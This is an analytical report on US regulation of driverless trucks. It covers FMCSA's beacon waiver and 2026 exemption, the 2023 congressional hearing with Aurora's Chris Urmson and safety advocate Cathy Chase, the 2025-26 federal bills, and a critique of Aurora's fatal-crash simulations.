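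FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025) supplied much of the detail that the agency had found missing ten months before. Each truck needed at least one rear-facing amber beacon on each side of the cab and one facing forward, all at least 100 inches above the ground. The beacons had to meet an industry brightness standard, flash at a different rate from the hazard flashers and have a backup power source. Companies had to operate mainly on interstates and could not carry passengers or hazardous materials. They had to report within five days any crash that happened when the beacons were on or should have been on. At the end of the term, they had to send the agency combined figures on how often, how long, where and why their trucks had used the beacons.

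The waiver gave the companies ten minutes to turn on the beacons, the same time a person has to put out triangles, even though the companies had told FMCSA that the beacons would come on immediately.

The waiver also barred states from enforcing conflicting laws against trucks in interstate commerce. This gave Aurora the federal preemption that Urmson had been requesting since 2019, though only on this narrow matter, and it did not require Congress to act. The dispute fits his broader argument poorly. He usually complained about rules that differ between states, but here the obstacle was a single national rule, which a federal agency took almost three years to relax.

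FMCSA reissued the waiver three times. The last, FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2026), was due to run until October 9, 2026.

### Ten hours of flashing lights

In the meantime, Aurora applied for a five-year exemption of its own. On April 15, FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2026) requested comment on the application. Aurora had 109 heavy trucks, expected to have more than 200 with Level 4 systems by the end of the year, and projected that thousands might operate under the exemption within five years. It proposed terms much like those of the waivers, but asked to add tankers and trucks pulling two or three trailers. This time the exemption would apply even with a human driver in the cab, and Aurora suggested that FMCSA consider extending it to conventional trucks.

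To show how motorists react to beacons, Aurora submitted the same two studies that FMCSA had found inadequate in 2024. It also submitted new data from its operations under the first waiver. In three months, 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles. That total must include trips with someone at the wheel, because it exceeds all the driverless miles Aurora had logged by the following June. The beacons had flashed for nearly ten hours altogether. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions involving a truck stopped with its beacons on.

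Those ten hours are useful evidence that the equipment works, but they provide very little evidence about crashes. If crashes happened at a steady average rate of *r* per hour of beacon use, the probability of seeing none in ten hours would be e^(−10*r*), which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.3. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record is therefore compatible with any rate up to 0.3 crashes per hour, or one every three hours and twenty minutes of beacon use. Nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near that high, but that belief is based on common sense about stopped trucks, not on Aurora's data. The 500,000 miles don't help either, since the beacons were off for nearly all of them.

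### OOIDA's objections and the 2026 exemption

OOIDA opposed the new application, as it had the old one. According to Land Line, it argued that Aurora's research did not show that beacons could adequately replace warning triangles across the full range of curves, hills, weather, trailer types and equipment failures. It also worried about complicated systems breaking down, saying, "In trucking, that is exactly when human drivers matter most." OOIDA's members stand to lose business to driverless trucks, but its complaint about the research was much like FMCSA's in 2024.

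In a comment quoted by CDLLife, the Texas Trucking Association, by contrast, called the beacons at least as effective as the existing devices and suggested that FMCSA could monitor them with the aim of allowing them on all trucks.

FMCSA granted the exemption for five years, from October 7, 2026 to October 7, 2031. *FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reported that autonomous trucking companies welcomed the decision while OOIDA questioned its safety. Other companies with Level 4 trucks can use the exemption if they notify the agency and meet its conditions. These resemble the waiver's conditions, but *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks* (Cruz, 2026) reported that beacons must now come on within five minutes instead of ten and that companies must report every year. The ban on passengers and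 hazardous materials remains, and each truck may use its beacons only within the area and conditions for which its company has validated it.

According to Cruz's summary, FMCSA replied to OOIDA that, given Aurora's studies and test data and the new requirements and controls, safety would be at least as high as with traditional devices. The agency added that beacons spare drivers from walking into traffic with triangles. In 2024 it had set that benefit aside because the application was not about trucks with ordinary drivers. This benefit matters somewhat more now that the exemption request covers trucks with a person aboard, and it could matter to roadside crews too.

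The controls answer several of the 2024 objections. FMCSA now has a defined device, a record of that device working on the road, and regular reports from the companies that use it. But the controls do not supply the missing baseline or show how a beacon performs around a blind curve, where OOIDA's case is strongest. Cruz does not list the agency's planned 256-driver experiment among the reasons for the decision.

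The annual reports could eventually provide better evidence. Lowering the upper bound from 0.3 crashes per beacon-hour to one per 1,000 beacon-hours would take about 3,000 hours of beacon use without a crash. At the rate of use under the first waiver, a fleet of 200 trucks would need almost 13 years to reach that total, and a fleet of 2,000 about 15 months. FMCSA would still need a comparable figure for triangles to know which device was safer.

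## The campaign for a national law, 2022 to 2026

FMCSA could relax the triangle rule on its own, but only Congress could pass a national framework, a single set of federal rules in place of differing state ones. Aurora sent its chief safety officer, Nat Beuse, to testify at a House hearing on autonomous vehicles in February 2022. Urmson appeared before the House highways subcommittee on September 13, 2023. At the time, Aurora was hauling more than 50 loads a week in Texas with two employees in each cab, and it hoped to operate without them by the end of 2024.

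At the hearing, Urmson sat on a panel with Jeff Farrah of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, Chris Spear of the American Trucking Associations and Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of insurers and of consumer, public health and police groups. No truck driver was on the panel. The transcript, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Future of Automated Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2023), is the fullest public record of Urmson defending his policy views against people who disagreed with them.

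### What Urmson asked for

In written testimony, Urmson (2023) asked Congress to pass a law "confirming" that the federal government regulates the design, construction and performance of autonomous vehicles. In 2019 he had asked for the same division of powers between the federal government and the states, using the same example of a right turn across a bike lane.

"Confirming" understates the change. NHTSA had no standard for how well an ADS drives, so states could write their own. A law that reserved the subject for the federal government would stop them from doing so, even if NHTSA never wrote a standard.

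He also wanted to keep self-certification, with each company using a safety case to decide when its vehicles were ready. He asked NHTSA and FMCSA to update rules written for human drivers and to move ahead with the rulemakings they had opened on automated driving. Until they finished, he wanted them to use exemptions as a "bridge" that would produce real-world data for later rules. He gave the example of the application for warning beacons, which was then eight months old.

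When members asked what Congress should do, he said he wanted state rules harmonized and wanted the committee to encourage the two agencies to adopt "ultimately performance-based regulation".

### What Chase wanted instead

Chase also wanted federal performance standards. But she wanted them to be in force before driverless trucks spread, and she wanted a person in the cab in the meantime. Her written testimony listed binding requirements, including:

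- standards for the ADS, its sensors, its software and its cybersecurity
- a "vision test" to show that a truck detects and responds to vehicles, people and objects
- a standard to keep each truck within the roads and conditions it was designed for
- a licensed commercial driver aboard at all times "for the foreseeable future", with extra training
- no large-scale exemptions from the FMVSS
- a safety report from each manufacturer, prompt reporting of crashes, and a public database of automated vehicles
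- suspension of an entire fleet when a defect affects all of it, until the company has fixed it

The vision test is Chase's best argument. Every state tests a person's eyesight before issuing a license, and no federal rule required an ADS to show that it could see. Representative Jesús García of Illinois asked whether federal law required much more than basic equipment, such as a steering wheel, and the reporting of certain incidents. Chase said it did not. Urmson objected that the FMVSS run to hundreds of pages and apply to these trucks, and that the government can remove vehicles that pose an unreasonable risk. Both points are correct, but the first doesn't rebut Chase's argument, because the standards do not cover driving. The government would normally use its power to remove vehicles after something had gone wrong.

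The requirement for a driver aboard is harder to defend. Chase did not tie it to any level of performance, so a company could pass every test on her list and still need a driver in each cab. Aurora's business depends on removing that driver. Chase and Urmson could probably have agreed on much of what a standard should measure, but not on what companies could do before it existed.

Urmson and Chase disagreed about exemptions for the same reason. Urmson saw exemptions as a way to collect the data needed to write a good rule, while Chase thought they would put the public in an experiment that nobody had shown to be safe. A poll that her group commissioned found that 86% of respondents were concerned about sharing the road with driverless trucks, and 64% said minimum government standards would address their concerns.

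### Road deaths, China and jobs

Urmson began with road deaths, about 42,000 a year in the United States, a number nobody disputed. The subcommittee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said that driver factors caused 94% of serious crashes. Chase rebutted this in written testimony, pointing out that NHTSA, in the report behind the statistic, describes the driver's error as often the last failure in a chain of events and warns against interpreting it as the cause of the crash. Removing the human driver therefore would not prevent 94% of serious crashes, even if the replacement made no mistakes.

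Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the full committee, questioned the industry's safety record. Farrah had reported that autonomous trucks had driven about 45 million miles. Larsen pointed out that the country measures road deaths per 100 million miles, and gave the rate as 1.24. At that rate, ordinary drivers would be expected to have 0.56 deaths in 45 million miles and would more likely than not have none, so even a record with no deaths would have been weak evidence that the trucks were safer.

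Urmson said the United States was ahead of China but that its lead was "fragile", and he offered harmonized state rules as part of the remedy. Chase cited a ranking by the accounting firm KPMG that put the United States fourth in the world in readiness for autonomous vehicles and China twentieth. She also noted that China required permits and limited where the vehicles could operate. These restrictions weaken Urmson's case more than the ranking does, because if China was catching up under a permit system, strict rules would not obviously make the United States lose its lead.

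Spear called the displacement of drivers "a myth". He said the industry was short of 78,000 drivers, and that he would look any driver in the eye and promise that their job was safe. Chase blamed bad working conditions for what she called a retention crisis, and cited a federal labor study that found no lasting shortage. Later, Representative Derrick Van Orden, a Wisconsin Republican, asked Spear what share of trucks would eventually be autonomous. Spear had no good data, and Van Orden told him that he therefore could not promise anyone a job.

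Urmson was more careful than Spear. His written testimony cited a 2021 Transportation Department study, which found that normal turnover would probably absorb any reduction in long-haul jobs without layoffs. That is reassuring for current drivers, but it implies that there may be fewer such jobs for future ones. At the hearing he also compared truckers to bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived. The comparison is too favorable to the technology, because a cash machine does only part of a teller's work, while Aurora's system is meant to do all of the driving between terminals. He told another member that someone would still have to back the trailer up to the dock.

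### The hardest questions

Eleanor Holmes Norton, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether Aurora could guarantee that its trucks would put people before property in a split-second decision. Urmson gave no guarantee. He described the safety case, then 29 fatal crashes that Aurora had recreated in simulation and that its system would have avoided.

Grace Napolitano of California asked what would happen if a stopped truck lost power to its warning beacons. Urmson said that several systems would have to fail at once, but conceded that someone would then have to put out cones. Hank Johnson of Georgia got him to agree that Aurora had supported laws making the operator of an autonomous vehicle liable for its negligence. Asked whether Congress should adopt that rule nationally, Urmson said that the existing liability system worked well. This answer is in tension with his wish for uniform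 law, because liability rules also differ from state to state.

Van Orden then asked all four witnesses whether they agreed that the country could not yet rely completely on autonomous trucks to move its goods. "Today we are not ready to rely on it completely, no," Urmson said. Farrah would not answer yes or no. Urmson's answer was more credible, and it fits the gradual rollout he had described to several members, beginning with one Texas interstate and adding routes as the evidence allowed.

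### The two bills

In February 2025 Urmson raised the idea of a national standard with Aurora's investors. By January 2026 the company had two bills to support, and Gerardo Interiano, its head of government relations, rather than Urmson, made the case for them. In *Driverless, not ruleless*, Interiano (2026) wrote that the bills would together create a national framework, and that Congress had a rare chance to pass it as part of the surface transportation reauthorization, the law that renews federal highway and transit programs every five or six years.

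Representative Vince Fong of California introduced the AMERICA DRIVES Act in July 2025. It would let Level 4 trucks cross state lines with nobody aboard and bar states from prohibiting such trips. It would also exempt the trucks from rules that make sense only for human drivers, such as limits on driving hours, and allow cab-mounted beacons in place of warning triangles.

The SELF DRIVE Act reuses the name of the House bill that failed in the Senate in 2018. It would bar states from regulating the design or performance of automated driving systems. Manufacturers would need a safety case, and the government would keep a national repository of safety data. The bill would also raise the cap on vehicles exempt from Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards from 2,500 to 90,000 per manufacturer per year.

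The safety case makes this bill better than its predecessor. The earlier bills would also have made companies report to NHTSA on how they addressed safety, but a safety case is easier to check because it ties each claim to its evidence. A safety case would still protect the public less than California's permit system does unless NHTSA could reject a weak one.

| Aurora's request | AMERICA DRIVES Act | SELF DRIVE Act | Without a new law |
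|---|---|---|---|
| Federal authority over design and performance | In part, by stopping states from blocking driverless trucks | Yes | Only where NHTSA has written a standard |
| Driverless trucks across state lines | Yes | No, it covers vehicles rather than trucking companies | Only between states that allow them |
| Beacons instead of triangles | Yes, with no expiry date | No | FMCSA exemption until October 2031 |
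| Higher limit on FMVSS exemptions | No | Yes | No |
| Self-certification | No change | Kept, with a safety case added | Already the law |
| More uniform traffic law | No | No | Federal guidance to states |

The trucking bill matters more to Aurora's freight business because the company's trucks do not need the larger exemptions, and a state ban would hurt the company far more than a state rule about sensors. Neither bill would resolve the right-turn issue.

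### Would autonomous trucks have avoided all 29 crashes?

Interiano argued for the bills by citing the simulation that Urmson had described to Norton. He wrote that "we recreated simulations of 29 real-world fatal crashes" on Interstate 45 and that autonomous trucks would have avoided every crash.

Aurora's own team ran the simulations. Beuse (2023), in *Preventing fatal collisions*, explained that the team used the available data to reconstruct fatal crashes involving human-driven heavy trucks between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022. It then replaced the driver who had initiated each crash with Aurora's system. The 29 cases are those in which Aurora's system could have been driving that vehicle.

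This choice makes a perfect score much easier to get. If a tired driver drifts out of a lane, almost any attentive driver in the same seat would prevent the crash. Crashes that somebody else starts are harder to avoid, and they are common. In nearly three-quarters of deaths in large-truck crashes, the critical event was another vehicle, person, animal or object in the truck's lane or moving into it, according to the subcommittee's staff memo for the 2023 hearing. Some of those cases may still be among Aurora's 29, since a truck that hits a stopped car could count as having started the crash. But Beuse did not report how many fatal crashes the team left out.

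Aurora had already had a collision of the harder kind. Urmson told the subcommittee that in April 2023 a car veered toward one of the company's trucks at more than 65 miles per hour. The system detected the car and began moving the truck onto the shoulder, but the car still hit it. Nobody was hurt, and the truck seems to have responded well. Still, the collision shows why Congress cannot use a test limited to the driver at fault to determine how many deaths the technology would prevent.

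The simulation also leaves out crashes that an automated truck might cause but a human driver would not, such as one after a sensor fault or an unnecessary stop. A count of lives saved would have to subtract any deaths in those crashes. Beuse also did not publish the full method, the crash data or the software's results in each case, so outsiders cannot check whether the rebuilt crashes resembled the real ones.

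Other studies used a wider design. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* covered all the suitable fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, over ten years. The 72 crashes yielded 52 simulations in which Waymo's system replaced the driver who started the crash and 39 in which it replaced the driver who had to respond. Aurora later took a similar approach to 14 fatal crashes on Interstate 5 in California, testing its system in both roles, as *Preventing fatal collisions* describes. Interiano chose the older and narrower Texas result, and applied it to "autonomous trucks" in general instead of only Aurora's system.

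His claim that a growing body of research finds autonomous vehicles less likely to cause injuries was better supported. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. That is strong evidence from real roads, though it covers robotaxis and not 80,000-pound trucks on interstates. In the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, its president, David Harkey, said current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion. The SELF DRIVE Act's data repository is meant to address that problem, and it may be the part of the bill that Urmson and Chase would both find easiest to support.

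### The case against preemption

Safety groups object that only the states currently examine these vehicles before they carry the public. Chase's main example was San Francisco, where the fire department had recorded 18 incidents in which robotaxis put firefighters or the public at risk. In August 2023, after a robotaxi collided with a fire truck, a California regulator had part of the robotaxi fleet cut by half. Robotaxis on city streets are a poor guide to trucks on interstates, as Chase partly acknowledged, but the example is useful for deciding who should regulate. The state could act within days because companies needed its permission to operate.

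Whether a state could still do that under a national law would depend on how Congress divided federal and state authority. In his testimony, Urmson left operations to the states. But California bases its operating permit on a judgment about how well the system drives. A ban on state performance rules could remove the basis for that judgment while leaving the permit in place, and courts would probably have to decide what authority the state still had.

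Preemption would also weaken the unions in the states where they have had the best chance of success. If federal law allowed trucks to cross state lines with no one in the cab, the human-operator laws that the Teamsters have sought in Texas and California could not stop driverless interstate freight. Chenoweth (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports that disputes of this kind were spreading in 2026 as the trucks moved from testing to deployment.

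Aurora replies that a truck crossing several states cannot carry a different set of equipment and permits for each. This is a serious argument for a single standard, but a weaker one for removing state standards before a federal one is in place. Spear, although he was on Urmson's side, asked for something closer to the single standard. He wanted a federal performance standard covering all 50 states, as well as agencies with the staff and expertise to oversee it.

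### Where the bills and rules stand

Congress had passed neither bill by December 2026, and the larger law that Interiano hoped would include them was late. In May, Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House transportation committee, introduced the BUILD America 250 Act, which would renew surface transportation programs for five years at a cost of $580 billion, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026). In July, Graves postponed the House vote until after the August recess, although the existing law was due to expire on September 30 (Ogozalek, 2026, *Graves*).

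The Senate was even slower. Its leading highway negotiators blamed the number of committees with a say over the bill, according to Roll Call's *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge* (2026). The House has a similar problem with autonomous vehicles, because one committee oversees FMCSA and another oversees NHTSA's vehicle standards. This is partly why Aurora had two bills to support.

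The deadline passed without a new law. Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that petitioners were urging House Democrats in mid-November to abandon the transportation bill as dangerous, and that the party's incoming leader on transportation discouraged hopes of a better one.

The Transportation Department has moved faster than Congress. In September 2026 Secretary Sean Duffy announced a national strategy for automated vehicles. The department's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* described it as a roadmap to put safety first, cut red tape and "unleash innovation". The strategy does not bind states or companies, and the rules are less advanced. In 2023 Urmson named two open rulemakings he wanted finished: NHTSA's on the safety of automated driving and FMCSA's on bringing automated trucks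 into its regulations. In 2026 NHTSA was still developing its first standards for ADS driving, and the triangle rule still applied to every truck not covered by FMCSA's beacon exemption.
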